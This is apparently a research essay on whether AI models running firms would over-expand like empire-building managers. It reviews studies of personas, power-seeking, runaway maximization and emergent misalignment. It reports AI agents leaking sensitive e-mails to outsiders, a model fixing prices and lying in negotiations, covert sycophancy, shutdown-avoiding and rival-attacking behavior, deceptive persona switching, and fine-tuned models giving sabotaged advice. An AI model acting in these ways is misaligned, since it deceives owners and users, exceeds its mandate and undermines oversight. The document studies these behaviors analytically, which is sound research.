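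Evidence against the claim that the motive is shallow would have to show a model that keeps pushing for size in new sessions, however the owner phrases the job, and accepts a loss to get it.

### An obliging professional

Marks and colleagues' account of post-training supports the case for inherited motives, but it can also support the case against them. If developers have spent months rewarding the replies of a careful, helpful professional, the model is most likely to act as that character, whatever job it is given. The character can show through even during role-play. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) records a model saying, in the middle of a role, that it was a large language model but also an engineer.

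A professional of this type fails its employer differently from an ambitious one. *Agents Aren't Agents* imagines a seller who tells a broker to describe a cracked house as well maintained. A human broker refuses because she could lose her license or be sued, but a model without safety rules writes the description. The self-interest that tempts managers to build empires also stops them from committing fraud on the owner's behalf, so a model without that self-interest lacks this restraint.

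In the real cases that Cheong and colleagues collect, AI agents obeyed the wrong person. One agent disclosed 124 e-mails containing sensitive details, such as bank accounts and medical records, after someone other than its owner described the request as urgent. In another case, an agent recognized that it should consult its owner before doing what an outsider wanted, but went ahead without doing so. Cheong and colleagues attribute such failures to models' inability to reliably verify who is giving them instructions, and to training that rewards them for responding to whatever instructions they read. A shopkeeping model with the same weakness might grant every discount a customer asked for.

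Wang and colleagues found a subtler version, which they call covert sycophancy. All 20 models they tested avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. They estimate that a model choosing between two questions that differed only in this respect would pick the uncomfortable one about one time in seven. An AI manager with this tendency might put off telling the owners that a division should close, which would look from outside like a human manager's preference for a quiet life.

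A model that merely approves requests can also look like an empire-builder. In the earlier example, where an investment of 10 is best for the owners, suppose the division heads submit projects that add up to 12 and the model approves them all. The result is the same investment of 12, and the same loss of 4, as under a manager with b = 4. But if the division heads ask for only 8, the compliant model invests 8, while the empire-builder looks for more projects and still reaches 12.

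The replacement claim would be wrong if a model kept expanding a firm after the owner, staff and customers had all made clear that they wanted it to stop. Expansion alone would not refute the claim, since the owner may have asked for it.

### Motives that nobody feels

The best reply to the skeptics is that most of what they say about a model's inner life is right but doesn't matter to shareholders. The owners in the earlier example lose b²/4 when the manager invests as if b were above zero, whether or not the manager enjoys running a larger firm. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes the models we interact with as having "quasi-desires", a term that lets us explain behavior by what a model seems to want without settling whether it really wants anything. Even Shanahan and colleagues, who deny that a model has an agenda of its own, accept that its role-played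 actions can do real harm.

This is a good answer to the claim that such motives are absent, but only a partial answer to the claim that they are shallow, because how long a motive lasts affects the kind of damage it does. A model that plays an expansive character for one afternoon can still sign an irreversible merger. Over many smaller decisions, however, the effects of unstable motives on the firm's size tend to cancel out. Suppose a model invests 12 in half its sessions, when an expansive character emerges, and 8 in the other half, when a timid one does. Each choice costs the owners 4, as much as a manager with b = 4 would cost them, but average investment is 10 and the firm never becomes too large. The owners' losses are serious but don't come from empire-building, and someone who tracked only the firm's average size would miss them.

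Memory could turn passing ambitions into lasting ones. Firms that use models for long projects typically give them files for plans, records and lessons, which the model reads at the start of each session. A firm can pursue a goal for decades without any one person keeping it in mind throughout, and a strategy document can likewise sustain a goal across a series of sessions. Perrier and Bennett object that such memory is "just another form of context", because the model itself never changes. That is true, but they also say that a corporation persists through stable legal practices, without a body or a brain. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) goes further and concludes that, on a wide range of philosophical accounts, AI agents built on language models can have beliefs and desires.

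Memory might carry a motive from one session to the next. In the earlier example of ambitious and cautious personas, the owner's prompt raised the probability of an ambitious persona to 63 percent, and one approved acquisition raised it to 87 percent. Without memory, the next session starts again at 63 percent. If the files record the approval, the next session starts at 87 percent, and a second approval raises the probability to about 96 percent. The firm's records would keep recreating a wish to expand, even if nobody had given the model a lasting one.

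An ambition stored in a file is still weaker than a human executive's, because the owner can read the file and delete the lines that express it. The model may also fail to retrieve those lines, or may read them and not act on them.

### Three tests of depth

Three tests can measure how deep a motive is: how long it persists, how stable it is under rewording, and how much assigned reward the model will give up for it. In each test, the experimenter gives the model accurate information about the firm, so that optimism can't explain the result, and works out b from how much the model invests.

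To test persistence, the experimenter runs the same firm through many sessions, once with the memory files intact and once with the files wiped between sessions. A persistent motive produces about the same b late in the run as early on. If b vanishes when the files are wiped, the ambition came from the files. If b survives, it comes from the model or the standing instructions, and changing the instructions will show which. The experimenter should also ask for the same decision many times. Shanahan and colleagues suggest a similar check for whether a model is making something up, because improvised answers vary much more between attempts than settled ones do.

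The rewording test changes only the language and keeps the facts, the assigned objective and the role fixed. People's choices also shift with phrasing, so a reasonable standard is that rewording should change b little more than asking again does. Existing results differ by subject. Leading models' medical decisions roughly met this standard in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026). In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) measured twelve models' attitudes to financial risk and found that these attitudes varied across prompts.

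Changing the role or setting in a prompt can affect a model much more than rewording the prompt does. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that paraphrasing a prompt shifted one model's preferences among countries far less than changing the context did, for example from a news article to a Reddit post. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports that in a survival simulation GPT-4o, a model from 2024, attacked a rival for its energy in 83 percent of trials, but in only 17 percent when the prompt called the situation a game. (The percentages suggest just six trials of each kind.) This sensitivity doesn't show that an inherited motive is shallow, since such a motive should depend on the role. A model passes the rewording test if it invests 12 whenever it is chief executive and 10 whenever it is a trustee, however the appointment is worded.

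Willingness to give up assigned reward is the hardest of the three to test, because a model has no money of its own to spend. Experimenters therefore tell it to maximize a score and see whether it accepts a lower one. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had models choose 1, 2 or 3 to earn that many points, and told them to earn as many as possible. In most versions, choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown or reduced computing power, whose severity ran from 0 to 10. A model motivated to avoid the penalty should have given up the top score more often as the severity rose. More than half of the 48 combinations of model and consequence showed no detectable trade-off, and only five showed a coherent one. But the consequences were hypothetical, and each model replied with a single digit.

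*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) tested models' preferences using coins and rooms containing different kinds of text. Claude Sonnet 4 chose its favorite theme 55 percent of the time on average when the choice was free, and 28 percent when the room with that theme cost ten times as much as the one with the theme it liked least. Claude Opus 4's rate fell only from 42 to 36 percent.

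For a firm, the reward at stake is the value that the owners have told the model to maximize. A manager with b = 4 gives up 4 units of it by investing 12 instead of 10. Now make excess investment more expensive by changing the value of the firm to

V(I) = 40I − 2I²

The best investment is still 10, but each departure from it now loses twice as much value as before. A manager with b = 4 maximizes 44I − 2I² and invests 11, giving up 2. A manager with a real private benefit therefore still sacrifices some value, but overinvests less as the loss from doing so grows. A model that returns to 10 as soon as it is given the firm's true value has no preference for size strong enough to make it sacrifice value. A model that stays at 12, where the loss is now 8, is not weighing size against value, and its expansion looks more like a fixed habit than a motive.

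## The case that expansion comes from the task or the training

An AI-run firm may expand too far even if its model has copied nothing from human executives. The cause could be instrumental reasoning, the owner's instructions or habits that training rewarded.

### Resources as a means to other goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the instrumental argument its best-known form in 2012. Some things, such as money, information and staying in operation, raise the chance of achieving many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent decision-makers are likely to pursue them. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because decision-makers with very different goals converge on the same means. For example, a model with the goal of curing a disease and a model with the goal of selling shoes could both use money.

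*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) formalizes the argument. Tarsney models a decision-maker that faces a tree of choices and chance events and always maximizes expected utility. Because we don't know what it ultimately wants, he draws its utilities for the final outcomes at random, without favoring any outcome. A goal is convergent if most such decision-makers have reason to pursue it, and power qualifies under several definitions. But Tarsney proves that no convergent goal can rank every pair of options. For example, whether a fleet of trucks or a portfolio of patents gives an AI manager more power might depend on what it wants to do later. The argument is more predictive when an agent can gain absolute or near-absolute power, which a manager with a fixed budget and a dozen competitors rarely can.

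An agent can also find something useful without pursuing it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He is arguing against the claim that AI systems would disempower humanity, which requires an appetite for power that very few people have. A manager can over-expand a firm with a much smaller appetite, since keeping surplus cash or buying a supplier breaks no law and troubles few managers' consciences. Thorstad's objection therefore applies less strongly to ordinary overinvestment than to an AI takeover.

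A more serious difficulty is that the firm's value in the earlier formula, V(I) = 20I − I², already includes everything that extra resources do for the owners. A model whose only final goal is to maximize V has reason to invest up to 10 and no further, however useful warehouses are in general. Instrumental reasoning therefore cannot produce an excess by itself. The model must also have some other final goal, such as keeping the firm alive at any cost, and that goal has to come from its instructions, its training or a persona.

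How strongly such a goal encourages expansion depends on its limits. Suppose an owner asks a model to ship 1,000 orders in five days, and the warehouse can ship 200 a day. A second warehouse that takes a month to open would be too late to help. A faster packing line would finish the job a day early, but that wouldn't count toward the target. A budget that covers only wages would rule out both. If the owner instead asks for as many orders as possible, with no end date, both become worthwhile, as does almost anything else that adds capacity. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta note in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that a goal with an optimal range gives less incentive for extreme behavior than one that always rewards more.

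A target weakens the motive to expand without removing it. Suppose machines break down at random, the chance of missing the target is 8 percent, and each spare machine halves that chance. The first spare adds 4 percentage points to the chance of success, the second adds 2 and the third adds 1. A model whose only goal is to hit the target will keep buying machines until the money runs out. If a miss would cost the owners 100 and a machine costs 3, the owners want just one spare, but the model will stop there only if it also takes the cost of the machines into account.

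### Doing what the owner asked

An instruction can supply a final goal that differs from V. Suppose the firm's revenue is 30I − I² and each unit of investment costs 10. Of this, 6 goes on running expenses and 4 is the return the owners could have earned by putting their money elsewhere. Subtracting the full 10 gives the familiar V(I) = 20I − I². The size of the firm then depends on which figure the owner tells the model to maximize:

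| Instruction | What the model maximizes | Investment | Value to the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize value after all costs | 20I − I² | 10 | 100 |
| Maximize accounting profit | 24I − I² | 12 | 96 |
| Maximize revenue | 30I − I² | 15 | 75 |

Accounting profit leaves out the 4 that the owners could have earned elsewhere, and revenue leaves out the whole cost of 10. In each case, a model that follows the instruction behaves like a human manager whose b equals the omitted cost.

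Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the reward that developers specify in training to an incomplete contract. No contract can cover everything a principal wants in every circumstance, and neither can an owner's instructions. They also quote an example of the general instructions that developers hope AI agents will be able to carry out: make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, starting from $100,000. Unlike "maximize profit", this instruction contains a target, a deadline and a budget, so a model that followed it literally would have no reason to keep growing the business once it had made the $1 million.

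Models may not follow instructions so literally. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He takes this as a sign that language models understand the unstated parts of an instruction. But a model's answer in a chat may be a poor guide to what it does in a long task. Marks and colleagues mention a simulated business in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximize profits, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. The instruction could explain this behavior without any influence from the tycoons in the training text, although the example alone cannot rule out that influence.

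Expansion may also serve the owners' interests. Hadfield and Koh cite the economist Frank Knight, who argued in 1933 that the chance of gaining a monopoly gives firms a strong reason to keep growing without limit. Economists attribute the limits on human firms' growth partly to the difficulty of coordinating and motivating people. Hadfield and Koh suggest that these limits may not apply to AI agents, which can exchange information almost instantly and which developers can design not to shirk. Easier coordination could then raise the amount of investment that is best for the owners, as a new market did in the earlier example. A firm that grew to match would look like an empire beside its human-run competitors but would still be the right size for its owners, though perhaps not for its customers.

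### Habits that training can reward

Programs can learn to hoard without training on human text. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Langosco di Langosco and colleagues trained a simple program to open chests with keys. When they put it in surroundings with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. In a similar experiment by Shah and colleagues, a program that had learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful kept chopping as fast as it could in new surroundings, and deforested them. In both cases, training had rewarded a means to an end so consistently that the program pursued the means for its own sake.

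An AI agent could pick up a similar habit from business tasks. Developers might reward it for closing sales and adding customers without ever training it on a case where it should stop. Thorstad doubts that such examples apply to language models, because any current model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests is a mistake.

The best way to isolate the effect of post-training is to compare versions of one model that share the same pretraining. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) did this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* with OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released versions from many stages of post-training. They gave 16 of these versions the same 76 scenarios. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer showed behavior such as evading shutdown, making copies of itself or deceiving people.

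The copy trained only on example answers showed such behavior in 25.0 percent of scenarios. A further stage, which taught the model which of two answers to prefer, raised the rate to 38.2 percent. The developers then used reinforcement learning with automatic checks, of the kind that can mark a mathematical answer or test code. The rate reached 46.1 percent after 200 steps and fell to 11.8 percent in the final release. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5 percent after training on example answers to 22.4 percent at the end.

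With pretraining held constant, the rate varied almost fourfold. But training did not simply make the model more acquisitive, and Alparslan and colleagues point out that a reward for correct mathematics or code gives little direct incentive to gather resources. A reward for sales might give more. Their evidence on acquisition is thin because none of the six scenario categories measured it directly. A second AI judge also agreed with GPT-4o on an average of only 69 percent of answers. Finally, the result doesn't show whether post-training gave the model new habits or moved it from one persona to another.

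### Goals that belong to no character

Marks and colleagues are unsure how fully personas explain an AI assistant's behavior, so they describe several possibilities for what else might influence it.

The most alarming view compares the model to a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. The model itself would have goals, possibly alien ones, and would play the assistant only because doing so serves them. Knowing the assistant's character would not be enough to predict the model's behavior, because the model could override or drop that character. It might run a chain of shops sensibly for years and then spend the firm's cash on something no human manager would want. The opposite view compares the model to an operating system that runs a simulation. The model has no goals of its own, so any goal belongs to a character inside the simulation.

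An intermediate possibility is that a model develops a router during post-training, a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play. If developers reward the model for keeping users engaged, the router could switch characters until one holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement, even if none of its characters wanted to.

Deception can arise in the same way. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a version of Alice who lies. Or it might switch to Bob when asked about those Olympics, which would mislead the user even though neither character lied.

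A router trained to increase revenue could build an empire even if none of the characters it played wanted one. It might play an optimist when forecasting demand for a new warehouse, a tough negotiator when buying the land, and an anxious treasurer when shareholders ask for a dividend. Each character would be sincere, so an auditor who questioned them one at a time would find nothing wrong. The auditor would have to compare their decisions to notice that forecasts were high whenever a project needed approval and low whenever cash might leave the firm.

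Evidence for goals of this kind is limited. In one test, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant solving a puzzle about dice, and tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water. They had the model continue the user's message instead of replying to it. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across many versions of the test, the pretrained model typically gave the two outcomes about equal odds. Post-training had therefore created a preference that appeared even when the model was not writing as the assistant. A shoggoth could explain this, but so could the assistant's traits carrying over into other text.

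Marks and colleagues think that much larger amounts of post-training would create more opportunities for a model to develop goals outside any persona. They suggest this might happen, for example, if a model directly operated equipment in hundreds of scattered factories, a setting similar to an AI-run firm. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, but they did not find that personas became a worse guide to behavior.

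### Runaway maximization in long tasks

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether models can keep a quantity within bounds over a long task. They used two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and ran each ten times on every task, with 100 steps per run. In the simplest task, the model decided at each step how much to consume. The quantity then changed by that amount, plus or minus a random disturbance, and the model saw the new level and its reward. Rewards were highest near a target level and lower on either side.

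Both models mostly succeeded with one quantity. With two independent quantities, they often did well at first and then lost control of one. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both under control for about 40 steps before it began consuming too much of one, which finished 227 above its target of 100. In another, it raised its consumption of one quantity by 5 at a time, with a few interruptions, from 15 at step 31 to 325 at step 99, and that quantity finished 10,978 above target.

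A different task rewarded the models for collecting two resources, with diminishing returns on each, so the best strategy was to keep them roughly balanced. In one run Claude 3.5 Haiku balanced them at first, but from step 11 it put everything into one resource and finished with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the other. Telling the models that balance would increase their reward improved their performance considerably, though GPT-4o mini still finished one such run with 1,105 units of one resource and 125 of the other. When the task was to harvest a renewable crop, Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much and GPT-4o mini too little, which a general appetite for resources does not explain.

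Pihlakas and Kuriakose published step-by-step records but no overall failure rates. Pihlakas and colleagues explain that averages would hide the pattern, because runs go wrong at different steps and either quantity can be the one that grows out of control. Some runs succeeded to the end, but those that went wrong usually did not recover. The experiments therefore show that runaway maximization happens, but not how often. Both models are also far behind current ones.

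Some of the expansion could come from the models following the prompt as they understood it. The prompt mentioned a range within which deviations carried no penalty, linked rewards to the models' actions as well as to the resulting levels, and included the instruction to "optimise for the best rewards". It did not directly instruct the models to hold each quantity at its target, so a model might have taken it as a request to consume. But both models coped with a single quantity under very similar wording, so a misreading is at most part of the explanation.

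A later version of *BioBlue* favors the hypothesis that models increasingly continue the pattern of their own recent actions, such as 15, 20, 25, instead of following the original instructions. If this is right, the tendency may come from pretraining, which rewards a model for continuing patterns, but the model would be imitating itself and not an executive. Why it happens only with more than one objective is still unknown. The models did not strictly need a record of their past actions for these tasks, so an experimenter could test the hypothesis by hiding the record and showing only the current levels. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that training may have instilled the habit in another way, either because reinforcement learning left models with a default of maximizing or because developers add up different rewards in a way that lets more of one make up for neglecting another.

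This behavior doesn't look much like an ambitious manager's. A manager with b = 4 invests 12 and stops, because beyond that point the loss of value outweighs the private benefit. GPT-4o mini kept adding 5 even as its distance from the target grew into the thousands. A closer human parallel is a department that adds 5 percent to its budget every year because it did so the year before. The experiments could not have revealed a private benefit, since Pihlakas and colleagues did not specify whose interests each quantity served. But the experiments do weaken Thorstad's reply about the keys and chests, because both models overshot after showing that they could hold a quantity at its target.

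### What each view predicts

Suppose a model is given the title of chief executive, accurate information about the firm and an instruction to maximize accounting profit, and it invests 12 where the owners want 10. An experimenter can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time. Removing the instruction would separate obedience from inherited ambition, because only the ambition would remain. Doubling the cost of overexpansion would not, because a model following an instruction that leaves out a cost of 4 would cut back to 11, just as the manager with b = 4 would. A trained-in habit would also remain after the instruction was removed, but changing the model's title should affect inherited ambition and not the habit.

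Comparisons between models with similar pretraining but different post-training are harder to interpret, because post-training can also change which characters a model tends to play. A difference between two such models is evidence of a trained-in habit mainly if it matches what each developer rewarded and persists across roles.

| Source of the excess | Remove the profit instruction | Change "chief executive" to "trustee" | Make overexpansion twice as costly | Change post-training, keep pretraining similar |
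|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited motive | Excess remains | Excess shrinks | Investment falls to 11 | Similar excess if both models play the same kind of executive |
| Shallow or absent motive | Little lasting excess before or after | Tone changes more than investment | Investment returns to 10 | Little lasting excess in either model |
| Assigned objective | Excess disappears | No change | Investment falls to 11 | Similar excess if both models follow instructions equally well |
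| Instrumental motive | Excess remains only if another open-ended goal does | No change if the goal is the same | Excess shrinks if the goal takes account of the cost | Similar excess if both models have the same goal |
| Trained-in habit | Excess remains | No change | Investment stays near 12 | Excess follows what each developer rewarded |

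## Evidence on whether traits in human text become lasting motives

A model can inherit an executive's ambition only if the traits of characters in its training text can carry over to the assistant persona, which would normally be the character running the firm. Researchers have tested whether traits carry over by adding text to a model's training and observing how the assistant changes. The traits they tested range from a dislike of spreadsheets to a willingness to commit blackmail, but don't include managerial ambition. No team trained a model on stories about empire-builders and then gave it a budget to see whether it overinvested.

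The assistant could inherit a style, a disposition or a motive from human text. A model that talks about "synergies" has picked up a style. A model that approves any acquisition a division head proposes confidently has a disposition, which is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. Only a model with a motive would resemble the manager with b = 4. It would look for acquisitions when nobody had proposed one, keep looking in later sessions and give up some of the firm's value to get them.

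### Traits learned from stories about people

*Story Imprinting* (2026) comes closest to the managerial case because the characters in its stories were human. The researchers had language models write thousands of short scenes, mostly of one person asking another for advice. They then continued training GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6 on this small collection (fine-tuning). Each example consisted of a request for a story and the story itself, so the models' only role was to narrate the characters.

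In one experiment, researchers trained copies of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories. None, 100 or 2,000 of these were sabotage stories, in which a knowledgeable helper gives good advice until another character insults him, then stays friendly but gives subtly harmful advice. Another model then played a user asking for advice on topics such as medicine, coding and home safety, and sometimes turned rude partway through. The copy trained on 100 sabotage stories, fewer than 2 percent of the total, gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. A copy trained only on benign stories gave harmful advice in 0.9 percent of conversations with rude users. One fine-tuned assistant gave safe advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, but recommended bypassing it after the user insulted it.

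This behavior is a disposition, since the harmful advice appeared only after an insult. The result was less clear in Kimi-K2.6, which sometimes withdrew good advice after an insult even without the sabotage stories, apparently because it treated the insult as a rejection of the advice.

A second experiment tested something closer to a motive. The helpers in its stories always gave correct advice about spreadsheets and never said how they felt about them, but in some stories the narration hinted at their feelings. For example, one character's fingers pause mid-keystroke when a colleague mentions the task. After training Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories, the researchers asked it to choose between spreadsheet work and giving someone emotional support. It chose spreadsheets 43 percent of the time if the narration had been neutral, 66 percent if the characters had seemed to enjoy them, and 16 percent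 if they had seemed to dislike them. The preference also spread to tasks that the stories never mentioned. Models trained on stories about characters who seemed to enjoy spreadsheets chose logic puzzles over recommending comforting books and films 61 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent after neutral stories.

A model can evidently learn a preference that no character states and then act on it, so it might also learn an ambition that executives do not admit to. But the model gave up nothing by making its choice, so the experiment shows that it had a preference but not how much it would give up for it.

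The researchers also tested which characters influence the assistant most by giving helpful and dismissive characters competing quirks. For example, helpful characters might start talking about bees whenever someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. After 4,000 stories of each kind, the assistant copied the helpful characters' quirk in about 50 percent of conversations and the dismissive characters' quirk in about 10 percent. When the researchers instructed the model to be dismissive, it copied the dismissive characters' quirk more often than the helpful characters' quirk. They call the assistant's tendency to copy characters similar to itself the affinity effect.

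Talking about bees is only a style, but the effect suggests which executives might influence a model. By default, a model should pick up more traits from a courteous and knowledgeable executive than from a brutal one, though it might draw on tycoons if instructed to act like one. Status also seems to matter. In one pair of story sets, the characters differed only in whether their mugs, sweatshirts and diplomas came from elite universities. The assistant copied the elite characters' quirk 49.6 percent of the time and the other characters' quirk 21.7 percent of the time. The model also picked up opinions. When the elite characters argued for putting future generations first, 54.8 percent of its free-form answers took that side, compared with 27.5 percent when the researchers had assigned the universities at random.

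These results fit poorly with the persona selection model. No familiar type of character in human text starts talking about bees when told not to do something, so the training seems to have added a new trait to a familiar type, the helpful adviser, instead of selecting an existing character. If ambition can spread in the same way, a model could become ambitious while staying as polite as before, and an auditor looking for a model that talks like a tycoon would miss it.

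Real training text is far more diluted than these collections. When the researchers mixed in ordinary chat data, simple quirks survived, but in a pretrained model the competing quirks transferred much more weakly once the mixture resembled pretraining text. Ordinary pretraining does provide some evidence, however. *Story Imprinting* describes work in which Grosse and colleagues estimated which documents had most influenced a model's statement that it did not want to be shut down. One of the most influential was about a person struggling to survive in a desert. This shows that human text shapes what a model says about survival, but it doesn't establish that the model has a motive to survive.

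### Descriptions of AI in pretraining text

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of pretraining text by training four models from scratch, each on about 550 billion words and word-pieces. One model read ordinary text, mostly from the web. Another read ordinary text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two read ordinary text plus about 1 percent invented documents, which described AIs behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other.

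They then asked the models 4,174 questions. Each described an AI assistant in a difficult situation and offered two actions, one misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers or users would want. In one question, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The misaligned action was always useful for many purposes, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose it before any post-training.

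| Pretraining text | Questions that the invented documents covered | Questions they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a large effect that extended to new questions. Bad examples had a small effect that did not.

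After post-training, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra examples of badly behaved AIs was also less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target. Marks and colleagues cite this study as evidence that descriptions of malign AI produce a more malign assistant, but after post-training that was true only when the bad examples came late in pretraining.

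By analogy, a model trained on many books about empire-builders might not have their ambition after post-training. Adding examples of restraint could do more to prevent that ambition than removing examples of empire-building. Many of the documents about well-behaved AIs described an AI that considered the misaligned action and then rejected it. The managerial equivalent would be a chief executive who considers an acquisition but pays the cash out to shareholders instead.

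Tice and colleagues measured a disposition using only multiple-choice questions. Their models were too small to run a business, and their post-training did not include the reinforcement learning that developers of leading models use heavily.

### Values from the start of training

The strongest evidence that values from pretraining can last comes from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, which inserted short first-person comments into about 10 percent of the pretraining documents. The comments judged the preceding text by a constitution, a written statement of the values the assistant was meant to have. Some models trained on the comments throughout pretraining and others only near the end, and all then went through the same post-training.

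Among the larger models, which had 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), those trained on the comments from the start made the risky choice in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often than those trained on them later. The gap was about 4 points in a smaller model trained on less text. The larger models with early exposure also ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the others put learning and creativity first.

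The researchers then tried to remove these values. They disabled the internal mechanism that produces refusals, which made all the models easy to trick into giving harmful answers, but the early group still gave the best answers about values. They also trained the models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching, which weakened the values of every model, but the early group kept its lead. A disposition that persists through both changes is more than a style, but it falls short of a motive because the tests compared the probabilities a model assigned to written options, and no option required the model to give anything up.

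Ambition learned from ordinary text would be less likely to last. The comments were written in one consistent voice, and the improvement on moral dilemmas appeared only when post-training used the same voice, which the researchers call persona binding. Text about executives doesn't have one consistent voice, and developers do not post-train assistants to sound like acquisitive executives.

Third-person comments also had almost no effect on how well a smaller model followed the constitution. Third-person stories had large effects in *Story Imprinting*, but they came at the very end of training and described what people did, while the comments came during pretraining and were judgments about a document. Most text about executives is in the third person and comes during pretraining, so in those respects it resembles the comments.

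### How bad advice brings out a villain

Fine-tuning sometimes gives a model a character that the new training text never describes. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure computer code and found that it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

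To find out why, they broke the model's internal activity down into 2.1 million features, each of which responds to some pattern in text, and looked for features that became more active after the training. The feature that most strongly controlled the malicious behavior responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made a normal model malicious, and suppressing it made a malicious model behave better. Their explanation is that the model had learned such characters in pretraining, and that activating one was an easy way to produce the bad advice that the new training rewarded.

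The team at OpenAI also produced emergent misalignment in o3-mini by using reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers, without showing the model any examples of them. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" persona. A reward can therefore bring out a character that came from human text, which makes it hard to separate a trained-in habit from an inherited motive. If a developer rewarded a model for sales it made by misleading customers, the model might also begin to act like a ruthless salesman in other parts of the business.

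The instructions may affect what a reward implies about the assistant's character. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which the user explicitly asked for insecure code. The model learned to write it but did not become broadly malicious, because writing insecure code on request is consistent with being helpful. Similarly, a model rewarded for expanding a firm might learn only to follow instructions if the owner asked for the expansion, but might learn that it is the sort of manager who expands firms if nobody did.

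Emergent misalignment is a broad disposition that lasts between sessions because it is part of the trained model, but it is easy to reverse. Training on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated malicious answers from a model previously trained on insecure code. The experiments could not have detected ordinary ambition, because the scoring counted only malicious, illegal or unethical answers and deliberately excluded those that merely expressed a wish for more power. The nearest hint of ambition is that models trained on insecure code mentioned a desire for control more often than models trained on bad advice.

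### The assistant's human neighbors

If post-training builds the assistant from characters in human text, it matters which ones. *The Assistant Axis* compared 275 characters in three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had each model play every character and recorded its average internal activity for each. In all three models, this activity varied most along a scale from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to analysts, reviewers and consultants. The default assistant was at the far end, beside the consultants.

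The assistant apparently inherited much of this from human text. When the researchers pushed pretrained models toward the assistant's end of the scale, the models more often described their job as something like a therapist's or a consultant's. This supports the mechanism behind inherited motives, but the characters in this case are helpful professionals. In two of the three models, "narcissist" and "hoarder" were among the five roles least like the assistant. That is somewhat reassuring, although people who hoard possessions may have little in common with executives who hoard cash.

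Models drifted from this default in conversations about a user's emotional troubles or the model's own nature, but hardly at all when helping with code or writing. Practical questions and tasks with clear limits kept them close to it, and much of the work of running a firm consists of these. A model's position depended mainly on the latest message and much less on its earlier position. This should weaken the spiral in which each approved acquisition makes the next one more likely, unless the messages keep mentioning the acquisitions.

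Role prompts are a bigger threat to the default assistant character. In Qwen 3 32B, the further a role moved the model from the assistant, the more likely it was to answer a harmful question in the next message, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The role itself also mattered, since demons gave more harmful answers than angels even though both were about equally far from the assistant. These results concern which character a model is playing and what that character is disposed to do, not whether the character wants anything enough to give something up for it.

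### Preferences that differ from people's

Some of what models prefer seems to come from post-training. Across the 50 versions of Marks and colleagues' coin-flip test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored the side that led to the task it preferred, while its pretrained version typically stayed near 50 percent. This shows when the preference appeared, but not whether it came from human text. The pretrained model was continuing a message from someone flipping a coin and had no reason to favor either side. Post-training may then have selected a character, learned from human text, who would hate to help poison a city's water. The test shows a disposition and not a motive, since the model again gave up nothing to act on its preference.

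One explanation Marks and colleagues consider is that the model learned to expect events to turn out as the assistant would like. In a firm, a model that favored a project could then overestimate demand for it and might invest too much because of that forecast. This would look to the owners like honest optimism, and correcting the forecast would remove the excess investment even though a preference had caused it.

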